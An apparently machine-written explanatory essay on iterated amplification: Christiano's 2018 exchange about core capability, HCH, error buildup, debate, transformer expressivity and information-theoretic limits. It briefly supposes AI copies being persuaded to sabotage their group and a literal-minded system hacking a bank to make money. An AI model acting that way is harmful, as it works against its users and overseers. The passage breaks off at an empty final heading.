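# Can a Fixed Reasoning Core Solve Hard Tasks Alone, or Does It Need Many Amplification Steps and Outside Information?

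## The question and the terms it needs

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people find too hard to judge directly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, developed it from about 2016 onward. The process starts with a weak question-answerer, such as a person working for only a short time, and has many copies of it work together on one task. A machine-learning model then learns to produce the group's output directly, and the process repeats with that model in place of the original. Christiano called a suitable starting point a core of reasoning. A short exchange in 2018 was about how able the core has to be and how much it has to get from elsewhere.

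### The exchange of 2018

It took place in the comments under Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* uses the word for an AI system that helps people find and correct the mistakes they made in building it, keeps them informed about its behaviour and leaves them in effective control. Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that amplification could preserve this quality. In the version he was criticising, each copy of the person sees only a small piece of the task, either because the whole would take too long to understand or because a short message has less room for something that would mislead her. Dai argued, by analogy with translation between languages, that people can apply much of what they know about one another only when they see a whole request in its context. He thought that a person who sees only fragments could not use that knowledge,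 so the system she belongs to would take requests too literally. If a user asked it to make some money, it might hack into a bank because it failed to infer that he would object.

Christiano had already accepted that a system that breaks tasks down would lose some abilities. He thought it could compensate by learning to use information in its surroundings, including human expertise. Dai objected that if the competence comes from outside, the copies at the bottom do little more than carry out literal instructions, and it is unclear why one should not train a model on the outside sources in the ordinary way.

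In the comments, Dai asked whether Christiano was hoping for a core that starts without these abilities but, with enough amplification, eventually works out how to learn them. Christiano said yes, and that he wanted a core that would become more competent with amplification and would not begin to work against its users as it grew. This competence included modelling the user, detecting ambiguity, and weighing the value of finding out more against the risk that the system's values drift in the process. He was not optimistic about finding a core "already highly competent" at these things.

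That remark puzzled another commenter, because a single amplification with unlimited computing time and unlimited queries to the world (looking things up, asking people, observing how they behave) ought to solve anything that repeated amplification could. The commenter suggested three things Christiano might have meant. Perhaps a highly competent core would have to work without querying the world, which he thought was unlikely to be possible. Perhaps he expected that one amplification would never finish practical tasks in a reasonable time. Or perhaps repeated amplification gives a system some other advantage, unrelated to time or information.

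Christiano replied that the core would not solve these problems if used by itself as a policy, or after a small number of amplification steps, and that it would probably have to query the world. The commenter then asked what a core has after many steps that it lacks after a few, apart from more computing power and information about the world. Christiano said he had not meant to suggest any difference beyond more computation and more data.

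Christiano and the commenter were using one word for two things. Christiano wrote Amplify(X) for a procedure that calls the policy X a bounded number of times, so a longer computation requires applying the procedure again to its own result. He guessed that the commenter was thinking of Amplify(X, n), a procedure that takes time n, where n can be as large as one likes. The commenter confirmed this, and both were satisfied that they disagreed only about terminology. The difference explains the confusion, because the claim that "a small number of steps will not be enough" means almost nothing unless each step has a fixed size.

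Christiano put "probably" only before his claim about querying the world, and stated his claims about the core alone and the core after a few steps without qualification. He was discussing abilities that depend on what a particular user wants, which a core built beforehand can contain only in general terms. Nothing he wrote in the exchange establishes whether the same holds for proving a theorem or repairing a program.

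### Policies, rounds and the unlimited tree

Christiano arrived at amplification because it is hard to specify what a powerful AI system should do. A system trained to imitate people would be no better than they are, and one trained to take actions that look good to people would be limited by their judgement. He wanted systems that improve on both. A written goal, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, omits nearly everything else people care about. The real consequences of a decision may take years or decades to appear, which is too late to use them for training. He therefore proposed leaving "good" undefined and instead defining an operation that turns any policy into a somewhat better one and can be applied repeatedly.

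Here, a policy is a fixed mapping from what a system is given to what it answers or does. A neural network whose weights no longer change is a policy. A person is also a policy if she receives a short written question, has a set time to answer it, and remembers nothing of earlier questions. One participant in the 2018 discussion observed that if the questions are short enough, one could in principle record her answer to every possible question in a lookup table and use the table in her place. The core is the policy the whole process starts from. It answers simple questions and does not change while the system is using it. A core call is one use of the core on one input, and it is a convenient unit for counting computation.

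Amplification builds a stronger but much slower policy by calling a weaker one many times, often on parts of a question. In Christiano's example, the weaker policy takes one second and the amplified system has a day, enough for 86,400 sequential calls, or more if copies run in parallel. The step size is the number of calls a single amplification makes to the policy it amplifies.

Distillation makes the amplified system usable by training a new policy to give in one call what that system gives in many. The amplified system either supplies answers for the new policy to copy or judges its attempts. The scheme handles tasks that people cannot judge alone by letting the person assessing the work put any number of questions about it to copies of the previous policy. Christiano expected that without this help she would not understand what the system was doing at all. He also thought distillation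 was the main practical attraction, since there may be procedures that work but take exponentially long, and training could turn them into something that competes with ordinary machine learning.

A round is one amplification followed by one distillation, and each round starts with the policy the previous round produced. Distillation usually loses some ability. If amplification raises a policy's ability from *x* to *x* + *a* and distillation then lowers it by *d*, the round ends at *x* + *a* − *d*. The policy therefore improves only if *a* is larger than *d*.

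Amplification without any limits is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation for "human consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may put sub-questions to copies of herself, who may do the same with further copies, to any depth. Nobody could run such a tree, but Christiano used it to think about where repeated amplification leads, because under some simple assumptions the sequence of increasingly amplified policies converges to something very much like it. So if no arrangement of copies of the person can accomplish a task, no amplification procedure built on her will reach a policy that can. It is an open theoretical question whether there is a core from which enough copies, suitably arranged, can carry out reasoning of any sophistication. Christiano calls this property universality.

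### Salt and sugar

Christiano illustrates amplification with the question of which dissolves better in water, table salt or table sugar. A policy, A, returns "I don't know" when given the whole question. A person with twenty seconds then tries to answer it using A. She asks A how to quantify solubility, and A replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. She asks the same about sugar, and A answers 2 kilograms. She concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt (the ratio is closer to 5.6).

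Three calls answered a question that one call could not. No information about salt or sugar came from outside, since both figures were in A from the start. The amplification contributed a sensible order of questions and one division. In Christiano's account, the person does both. A system made only of core calls would need one or two more calls to split the question and compare the figures, and a core that can do both.

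The same example shows how the two usages of "amplify" differ. Suppose the person wants to rank salt, sugar and baking soda by solubility, A also has the figure for baking soda, and a single amplification may make at most three calls. One step is no longer enough, because she needs four answers from A, one on how to measure solubility and three figures. Two steps are enough. In the second, she calls the amplified policy, which already compares pairs, once for each of the three pairs. Each comparison makes three calls to A, for nine in total, three of which are the same question about measurement. With Amplify(A, n), she would set n to four and need only one step.

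| Way of ordering the three substances | Steps | Calls to A |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify(A), at most three calls | 1 | 3, one answer short |
| Amplify(A), applied twice | 2 | 9 |
| Amplify(A, 4) | 1 | 4 |

Any number of amplifications can be unpacked into one large computation that uses only the core and whoever directs it, because each call to an amplified policy can be replaced by calls to the policy beneath it. With *k* calls per step and *m* steps, the computation makes up to *k* to the power *m* core calls. This equivalence is why Christiano and the commenter could agree so quickly. A distillation between the two steps would reduce the calls the person needs from nine to three, since the new policy would make each comparison in one call. It would not change the system's information about salt and sugar unless the model picked up facts elsewhere during training, and those would count as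 data.

Now suppose A lacks one figure and returns "I don't know" when the person asks how much sugar dissolves in a litre of water. She can rephrase the question, ask about half a litre, or take a vote among a thousand copies, but none of this will help, however many calls she makes. To see why, suppose two worlds are identical except that a litre of water dissolves 2 kilograms of sugar in one and 200 grams in the other. Nothing in A depends on the figure, so A is the same policy in both worlds and gives the same answer to her first question. Her next question can depend only on the answers so far, so it is also the same in both worlds, as is the reply, and so on to the last call. She therefore reaches the same conclusion in both worlds, and it is wrong in at least one. If A answers partly at random, its answers have the same probabilities in both worlds, so she still can't tell which world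 she is in. An unlimited tree of copies would fail for the same reason, but she could measure the figure in a few minutes with a litre of water, a bag of sugar and a kitchen scale.

The argument assumes that A contains nothing that depends on the missing figure, which is seldom true of real cores. A policy without the figure might still contain a recipe for a syrup made of two parts sugar to one part water by weight, and a few more calls would then show that sugar dissolves far better than salt. More computation helps in that case because the figure, though not stored, follows from what is stored. An "I don't know" from a single call doesn't show whether the figure can be derived this way.

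The 2018 claim raises two questions. The first is how much computation a given core needs for a given task, meaning how many core calls it takes and whether a few steps of modest size can supply them. The second is which data the task needs beyond what the core and the task statement already contain or imply, and who or what can provide them. The answer to one question affects the other. For example, a core that can derive a solubility doesn't need a handbook, but looking the figure up takes fewer calls. When a system improves after more steps, the improvement may come from the extra computation or from information that arrived during those steps, and only a comparison that holds one of them fixed can separate the two.

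Dai wanted to know whether anything short of building such an AI and watching it could settle his disagreement with Christiano. He supposed that clear results on tasks like modelling a user would require a great deal of amplification, more than a project such as Ought could provide. Ought was then running experiments on amplification with human participants.

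## Theory: how much computation a core must be given

Dai's guess that a clear test would take a great deal of amplification fits how Christiano set up the theory. Christiano asked which policies repeated amplification can reach from a given starting point. He left open how long that takes, and he did not require a core to be good at hard tasks.

### Reachability and obstructions

His definition, from 2016, starts with a class of policies that take little compute to run, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can implement. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if people would be at least as happy with A in any situation likely to arise in practice. Let A⁺ be the amplified version of A. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if the class contains a policy B such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

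This describes a chain of policies in which each takes little enough computation to run as a single call, and none is better than the amplification of the one before it. Distillation has to produce each new policy from the amplified previous one. The chain can be any length, so a core that reaches an excellent policy after ten thousand rounds satisfies the definition as fully as one that reaches it in two.

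An obstruction divides the class into a lower and an upper part such that no policy in the lower part, once amplified, is as good as any policy in the upper part. If a policy is unreachable, some obstruction explains why. Christiano hoped researchers would find better amplification procedures and sharper obstructions until the two met. His worked example, a random function stored in one person's head, is about missing information, which more computation cannot supply. One reader pointed out a difficulty that does concern computation. Very many policies are no better than A⁺, and some of them may amplify further than A⁺ does, but there is no obvious way to tell which.

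The person and the amplification procedure completely determine the HCH-like limit that repeated amplification approaches. To show how demanding that limit is, Christiano imagined asking copies of a person to write a very good textbook on general relativity, when each copy works for one day and has never studied calculus. Perhaps no material could teach such a person the theory in a day. The understanding would then have to be spread over many copies, none of whom understands the theory, and they would still have to explain it correctly in writing. He thought this sounded hard and offered no solution.

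Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies who know only arithmetic at the start of the day and understand algebra by the end. He asked how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives and has no everyday metaphor to explain it. He doubted that any number of people of below-average intelligence, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. But he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, and he proposed settling the disagreement with experiments on simpler tasks.

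### The lookup table

Christiano argues that a modest core might be enough because a lookup table can stand in for a person who answers only short questions. Suppose a system breaks every task into pieces so small that the person only ever sees the billion most common questions. If a person restricted in this way is universal, then using the table enough times, in the right arrangement, produces arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Each use only finds a row, so the sophistication has to come from the number and order of uses, which means a core this simple needs a large number of calls.

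Christiano's most detailed scheme for arranging the calls, which he named meta-execution, gives an idea of how large the computation can be. A copy working on a task sees a few short messages containing pointers, which are references to other messages or copies. The copy can follow a pointer, start a new copy, send a message or reply. When the system has an answer, it reads the answer out through further small questions. If the answer is a sentence of 100 characters, the system asks for each one which character comes first, what its numerical code is and what remains of the sentence. It then works out the code by asking repeatedly whether the number is zero, whether it is even or odd, and what half of it is. An ordinary letter's code has seven binary digits, so this takes about two dozen questions per character and well over 2,000 for the sentence. Christiano gave a billion operations as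 an example of a budget for a whole task.

The pointers are essential because they let a short question refer to an object of any size. Without them, a copy that can receive only a billion different questions is still limited to those questions, however many other copies it consults. Amplification could improve its answers to them, but it could never take in a longer question.

Universality here has to mean more than the ability to run any program. Some Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation with fewer than thirty rules and enough memory. A core that followed such rules for long enough could run a program for general intelligence if someone gave it one. Yudkowsky compared this to training an immortal dog to operate a Turing machine. This would not give Christiano what he wanted, because the good intentions of the core's copies would not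 influence a program they did not understand. The open question is whether the core's own answers, suitably combined, lead to good methods of reasoning that the copies can steer.

Christiano argued that if people are universal at all, such a table exists, because it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. He thought finding a small one would require a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification worked, he thought it was about equally likely to use an explicit core that people understand or a messy one learned from human behaviour.

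He later tried to make the property precise in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). The essay compares a question-answering system with other computations by the beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to each. Suppose E¹ and E² are two sets of expectations about uncertain quantities, and a judge has expectations of her own, E. In Christiano's definition E¹ dominates E² from the judge's point of view if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two,

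E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

Whatever the judge learns about E¹ and E², she still trusts E¹. If she hears that E¹ puts X at 10 and E² puts it at 20, she expects about 10. A universal system would dominate every other computation in this sense, but no fixed system can, because some computation always has more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore asked for a family of systems whose resources grow with the computation they must match. He hoped the system would need to be only slightly more powerful than that computation, much as a universal Turing machine runs any other machine with a modest slowdown.

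The most important part of the definition is still informal, because Christiano had no exact account of which ascriptions of belief are reasonable. Whether a system passes also depends on who judges it, since a judge who knows a fact that the system lacks will not trust it on that fact. Christiano saw that this is a problem for the lookup table. A person who sees only small questions loses some abilities, and a judge who still has them will find that the restricted system falls short. The definition does not settle whether that system could still be good enough.

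### Many small steps or one large one

Suppose each amplification makes ten calls and the process runs for six rounds. If distillation were perfect, one call to the final policy would match a million (10⁶) calls to the core. At 15 minutes a call, that is 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This total leaves out the calls that split questions and combine answers, one at each of 111,111 nodes in the tree. With enough copies working in parallel, the work could finish in about two hours, because the tree is seven levels deep.

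A single step of 1,000,000 calls does the same amount of reasoning as six rounds of tenfold amplification, but training it takes far more calls. Suppose a distillation needs 10,000 examples of the amplified system at work. Each example takes ten calls to the previous round's policy in the six-round version, but a million calls to the core in the one-step version.

| Calls per step | Rounds | Calls per training example | Calls for 10,000 examples a round |
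|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 600,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

If the core is a person, the last row requires 2.5 billion hours of her time. The first row requires her for 100,000 calls in the opening round, or 25,000 hours. After that, a trained model answers the sub-questions while someone directs each example. The need for human time also limits how long each call can be. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano let his simulated people work for only a day because nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month.

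Small amplification steps require more rounds of distillation, and each round adds error. Suppose the core is faultless, every one of the ten calls in a step has to be right, and each distillation makes the new policy wrong on a random 1% of questions. After the first round the policy is right 99% of the time. In the second round, all ten calls are right about 90% of the time, and distillation lowers accuracy slightly further. After the third round the policy is right on only a third of questions, and after the fourth on about one in 70,000. A single large step followed by a single distillation would leave it right on 99%. Errors do less damage in real tasks, since a person who gets a strange answer can ask again, but the calculation shows why Christiano wanted amplification to gain more than distillation loses in each round.

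One commenter on Christiano's proposal took this as a reason to drop the iteration. He suggested imitating the 100 or 1,000 best researchers, letting the imitations work together for a very long time, and training a model once on what they produce. Another commenter answered that nobody has such imitations, that one could realistically start only with a vague imitation of a person that behaves sensibly for a short time in familiar situations, and that the iteration is meant to make something useful out of that. Christiano agreed that any safe form of amplification could also be used to build a safe system without repeated training, though that system would need a great deal of computation. He compared this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which needed an underlying algorithm that would play perfectly with unlimited computation. Training made it possible to approximate that algorithm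 with a practical amount of computation.

Yudkowsky described the approximation in AlphaGo, its predecessor, in much the same way. The network learns to compress part of a short tree search, so searching again on top of the network is stronger than the previous search but weaker than a real search of the combined length. He contrasted this with a recurrent network, one that feeds its internal state back into itself, whose Go play improves for a while as it runs and then levels off. A second network that jumps straight to the state after 100 iterations saves time, but it cannot raise the level at which play stops improving. Step size changes how much computation it takes to approach the limit, and experiments with board games and trained networks have since measured the size of this effect. The limit itself depends on the core.

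### How errors build up

Even without distillation, errors in individual calls make long computations unreliable. If a task needs 1,000 calls to all be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

The obvious remedy is to ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are wrong. That happens about once in 100,000 questions, so all 1,000 majority answers are right about 99% of the time, using 5,000 calls. For a task with a million questions, five votes are not enough, because about ten majority answers would still be wrong on average. Nine votes bring the chance of complete success back to about 99%. The number of votes needed grows slowly with the length of the task, so computer scientists regard random errors as manageable.

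All this assumes that the errors are independent. A deterministic policy gives the same answer every time it gets the same question, so voting adds nothing. Copies that answer partly at random still share the core's mistaken beliefs. If every copy is wrong in the same way on one question in a thousand, then 1,000 calls all succeed at most 37% of the time, even if voting removes every other error.

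Reliability amplification is Christiano's name for the problem of turning a policy that usually works into one that fails much less often. In his proposal, three copies of the policy discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and vote on which suggestions they approve. The system then picks one of the most approved. If a single copy goes wrong with probability ε, two out of three go wrong with probability about 3ε². The hard case is when one copy is bad and two are good, because the good ones must then recognise good suggestions better than chance.

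A step of capability amplification, by contrast, raises the error rate. If the step makes ten calls that all have to be right, an error rate of ε becomes roughly 10ε, and a majority vote over three such results makes it about 300ε². The amplification step and the vote together therefore lower the error only if ε starts below about 0.33%. One combined step takes an error rate of 0.1% down to about 0.03%, but it takes 1% up to 2.6%, and a second step raises that to about 13%. Distillation then adds its own errors, which also have to stay small. Christiano gave the argument in general form and thought it plausible, though far from certain, that a suitable pair of procedures exists.

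He also listed reasons why ordinary redundancy carries over badly to reasoning. Sound copies will agree on the one right answer to a multiplication, but a decision may have many right answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that choose good answers can't recognise each other's, the bad answer keeps its 1% chance however many copies vote. Over a sequence of decisions, three sound copies may each have a different plan, and unless they can write down a common one, following any single plan makes the group depend on one copy again. Arguing also takes time away from the task.

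Some inputs make a copy go wrong every time. In Christiano's example, a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group would persuade all ten copies if they all saw it. He proposed breaking questions down until each piece is too simple to carry such an argument, which again means more calls. He measured a question's complexity by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it at random, and he counted a sub-question as simpler than its parent only if it omits enough detail. When a question splits into 16 parts, each part has to lose about five bits, so that it could have come from more than about 32 equally likely parents. He felt fairly safe in assuming that 100 million random questions contain nothing that would corrupt a careful, well-briefed person, but quite unsafe in assuming the same of 10³⁰. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds could test about two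 million a year.

### What trees of copies and debates can reach

If we ignore errors, complexity theory gives a measure of how far amplification can go. It sorts problems by how the resources they need grow with their length. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is much larger than the other two.

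*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to analyse a related proposal, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. It models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, and a judge checking answers proposed by one system can answer questions in NP. Each further exchange of argument and counter-argument adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of exchanges may grow with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE.

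One of their examples is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of the counts must be too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and they repeat this until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For n = 100 the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers, but the debate takes only about 100 exchanges, and the judge does some addition and one primality test. The same method shortens long chains of reasoning. If Alice and Bob disagree about the state of a deterministic simulation after a million steps, they can halve the disputed stretch 20 times and let the judge check one step.

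A tree of copies can solve the same class of problems. Any PSPACE question can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in a game of alternating yes-or-no moves. A person given a position asks one copy what happens if the next move is yes and another what happens if it is no, then combines the two replies by a simple rule. The tree has one level per move, so a 50-move game needs 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, calls at the bottom. The tree cannot go beyond PSPACE as long as the people work in polynomial time, their messages are short and the depth grows only polynomially, because a single computer could walk through it and remember only the current branch. If the depth is unlimited, the tree can also solve problems that take exponential time, because a copy can find what a memory cell holds at step t by asking what its neighbours held at step t − 1, and so on back to the start.

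The debate needs one judgement where the tree needs 10¹⁵ calls, but only because the players know which line of argument wins. Irving and colleagues describe them as exponentially smarter than the judge. In a real system, the computation would move into training the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's share further by proving that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of queries the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. This is good for oversight, but it doesn't show how much computation a core needs when nobody stronger is available to point to the right branch. Irving and colleagues called their results analogies only and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE.

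### What one pass through a network cannot do

Most cores in use today are transformers, the neural networks behind large language models. A transformer passes its whole input through a fixed number of layers and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. It can then add that token to its input and produce another. The tokens it produces before its answer are called a chain of thought. If one pass through the network counts as one core call, each token in the chain is another call that can build on all the earlier ones, so theorems about chains of thought also tell us about the number of core calls.

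Without intermediate tokens, a standard transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of intermediate tokens affects which problems a transformer can solve. The table gives an example for a 1,000-token input, ignoring constant factors.

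| Intermediate tokens | For 1,000 input tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Quadratic | about 1,000,000 | Includes whether one point in a directed network leads to another |
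| Any polynomial | varies | Exactly P |

They proved that t tokens are enough to carry out t steps of a Turing machine. The network uses its output as memory, recording what the machine did at each step and looking up earlier entries when needed. They found no concrete reasoning problem on which a logarithmic number of tokens would help. They also noted that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is likely to be intractable in practice. The impossibility results depend on standard conjectures, for example that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing all finite-state machines. The constructions assume idealised attention and slightly altered normalisation.

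Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result for circuits. With T(n) written steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates, because it writes down each gate's value and reads it back as input, which resets the depth to zero. They also trained models to combine a sequence of permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy stayed near 20% for most of training, which is chance level for five possible answers.

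A core can also take its steps internally, without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) collects results on looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers repeatedly before producing output. They can match the deterministic computations of a chain of thought in as many iterations as the chain has steps, and when that number is logarithmic, they can do strictly more. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

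These theorems also limit what a tree of calls can do when the calls run in parallel. If each call is a single pass and the tree always has six levels, with a polynomial number of calls at each, the whole tree is a deeper circuit of fixed depth. It therefore stays within TC⁰, even with a million calls. A tree can do more if the number of levels grows with the input. To follow a finite-state machine over 1,000 symbols, for example, a copy can give half the symbols to one copy and half to another, then join the two results. This takes about ten levels and 2,000 calls, whereas a single chain of thought would take about 1,000 sequential steps. Most theorists doubt that any such shortcut exists for the hardest problems in P. If they are right, the calls for those problems must run one after another, however many copies are available.

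### From the limit to an actual task

The theorems describe how the required resources grow with problem length, but an actual task has a fixed length. For any fixed length, a large enough network could in principle answer in one pass, so these results do not rule out a strong core that solves a particular hard problem unaided. The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. They also assume that the core makes no mistakes and has already been given a good program to follow.

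The last assumption, that the person knows how to split the question at each level, leaves out much of the work. Suppose instead that she has three plausible ways to split it at every level, each needing ten calls, and can tell which was right only after trying all three. Each question then takes 30 calls instead of ten, and six levels take 729 million calls instead of 1,000,000. At 15 minutes a call, the work grows from 250,000 hours to 182 million.

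## Theory: what a core cannot work out by thinking

If a core does not know how to split a question, a system can make up for this with enough extra calls. But no number of calls will produce a fact that the core neither contains nor implies. Christiano gives an example of this that does not depend on how clever the core is.

### A function with no rule

In an appendix to *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano imagines that his brain encodes a random function. Someone reads him a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and he replies with a zero or a one. Each reply was fixed at random long ago, so the only way to learn it is to ask him.

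If the amplification procedure lasts one day, or 86,400 seconds, nobody can read him more than 86,400 digits in that time. Some policies can be built entirely from his replies to strings of at most that length. Amplifying one of them combines it with a day of his help, which can add only more replies to such strings. The result is another policy of the same kind, however many rounds are run. None of these policies can do better than guess his reply to a string of 86,401 digits, because that reply is unrelated to any of the others.

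Extra copies of him do not help. Two copies could each listen to half of the long string, but their replies to the halves can't be used to work out the reply to the whole. Pointers don't help either, since he has to hear the digits themselves. A single session of a day and one second would be enough, so this is an exception to the rule that many small amplifications can do whatever one large one can. The longer session includes more contact with the person, so it adds data as well as computation.

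Now suppose his reply follows a rule, and he says "one" whenever the string contains an odd number of ones. Copies can then split a string of any length among themselves and combine their results, as with the finite-state machine.

Thinking can also recover a rule that nobody has stated. Suppose the strings have 20 digits, and he replies "one" when the number of ones in certain positions is odd, without saying which positions. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings and equally many possible rules. Someone who knows the form of the rule can read him the 20 strings that each contain a single one. From his replies she learns which positions count, and she can work out the other 1,048,556 replies herself. If she had only guessed the form of the rule, she could test her guess on 30 more strings, and a random function would agree with it on all of them about once in a billion times. If his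 replies were random, she could learn nothing about the rest from 20 of them and would have to ask about all 1,048,576 strings.

If a rule is short, that guarantees only that unlimited computation could find it. A modern cipher with a 128-digit binary key is a short rule, and two known pairs of message and encrypted text are almost certain to fit only one key. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. People run into the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Challenge*, a puzzle on the forum LessWrong, offers a data file and asks for the short program that generated it. Readers had quickly solved an easier puzzle, in which each number was a simple function of two earlier ones. The new program uses only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, and runs for nearly ten minutes. The puzzle's author would be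 "shocked" if anyone found the program, and wanted to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. Solvers have plenty of data but no way to search through the possible programs.

### How many questions a search needs

Many practical searches lie between coin tosses and a simple rule. Suppose exactly one of 1,000,000 items has some property, nothing indicates which, and the only available test examines one item at a time. The item is equally likely to be anywhere in the testing order, so finding it takes about 500,000 tests on average. More computing power does not change this number. A thousand copies of the system testing in parallel could finish a thousand times sooner, but they would still use about 500,000 tests in total. A search limited to 100,000 tests succeeds one time in ten.

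If the searcher may ask any yes-or-no question, about 20 are enough. She asks whether the item is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on until one item is left. Nineteen questions would not always be enough, because 19 answers can form only 524,288 combinations, fewer than the number of items. Yudkowsky gives a more general form of this limit in *That Alien Message* (2008): no observer, however clever, can expect one more bit of data to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Testing a single item removes far less than half, because the answer is almost certainly no, and the first such test yields about 0.00002 bits.

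Good reasoning can bring a search closer to this floor. Suppose the items are water samples, one of them contaminated, and the test can detect the contamination in a mixture. The searcher can then mix half the samples, test the mixture, and repeat the process on whichever half contains the bad sample, finding it in 20 tests. Thinking of this method requires no outside information, and it saves almost 500,000 tests on average compared with testing one at a time. Knowledge also helps. If the core already contains enough information to narrow the search to 1,000 items, testing one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, and halving takes ten.

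Unreliable answers increase the minimum number of questions. If each answer has a random one-in-ten chance of being wrong, it carries only about 0.53 bits, so a dependable search needs roughly 38 questions instead of 20, however well the searcher chooses them. Quantum computing is one exception to the figure of 500,000 checks, since it could find the item with about 800. But the check would have to be a program that the machine can run on many items at once in superposition, which rules out asking a person or testing a water sample.

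### Information that is present but unusable

Information theory has a general version of these limits. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on X can increase it. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Let X be all that a system has, the core and the task as given, and let Y be a fact it needs. If X and Y have no mutual information, nothing the system computes from X will carry information about Y, even after a million core calls. The example of two worlds in which sugar dissolves differently is a special case.

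Thinking can make information easier to use even though, by the inequality, it never adds any. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. The encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original, because anyone with the public key and unlimited time could decrypt it, but a reader with limited time can use only the original.

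They therefore define information relative to an observer who has a limited set of ways to make predictions, which they call V. The cost of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what turned out to be true. H_V(Y) is the lowest average cost she can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest she can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

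I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose Y is whether an army will attack, and the odds are even. Without a message, the observer's average log loss is one bit. If she has the encrypted message but can't decrypt it, her loss is still one bit, so the usable information is zero. If the decrypted text lets her predict correctly 90% of the time, her loss falls to 0.47 bits and the usable information rises to 0.53 bits. If V contained every possible method of prediction, usable information would equal mutual information, and decryption would make no difference.

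Computation can therefore create usable information, violating the data processing inequality, but it can't create it from nothing. Xu and colleagues prove that when X and Y are independent, the usable information is zero whatever methods the observer has. Amplification has the same limit. In the salt and sugar example, the core held both figures from the start, and amplification only made them usable. A participant in a later discussion of why HCH might fail said much the same. Reasoning makes up for missing evidence only in the sense that it brings usable information closer to mutual information.

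Usable information is never negative on average, because Xu and colleagues require V to include the option of ignoring X. But *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), using the same framework, points out that the corresponding quantity can be negative for a single example, which means that the trained model would have predicted better without the input. So a system can do worse on a question after receiving true and relevant information.

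Distillation can't get around the limit either, unless new data enter during training. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model can't gain information by training on its own answers. Such training can still help, it argues, because language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. A model can generate many answers, select the best by its own judgement and train on those, which the paper calls sharpening. If a good answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, finding one takes 1,000 calls on average before training and about one after successful training.

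This saves a lot of computation, but it works only if good answers appear at all and the model can recognise them. Huang and colleagues prove that training on selected answers has the best possible worst-case performance when the starting model already gives good answers enough probability. They also analyse a reinforcement learning method that can sometimes do without that condition by exploring during training, but it still relies on the model's own judgement of what is good.

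### Three frames of a falling apple

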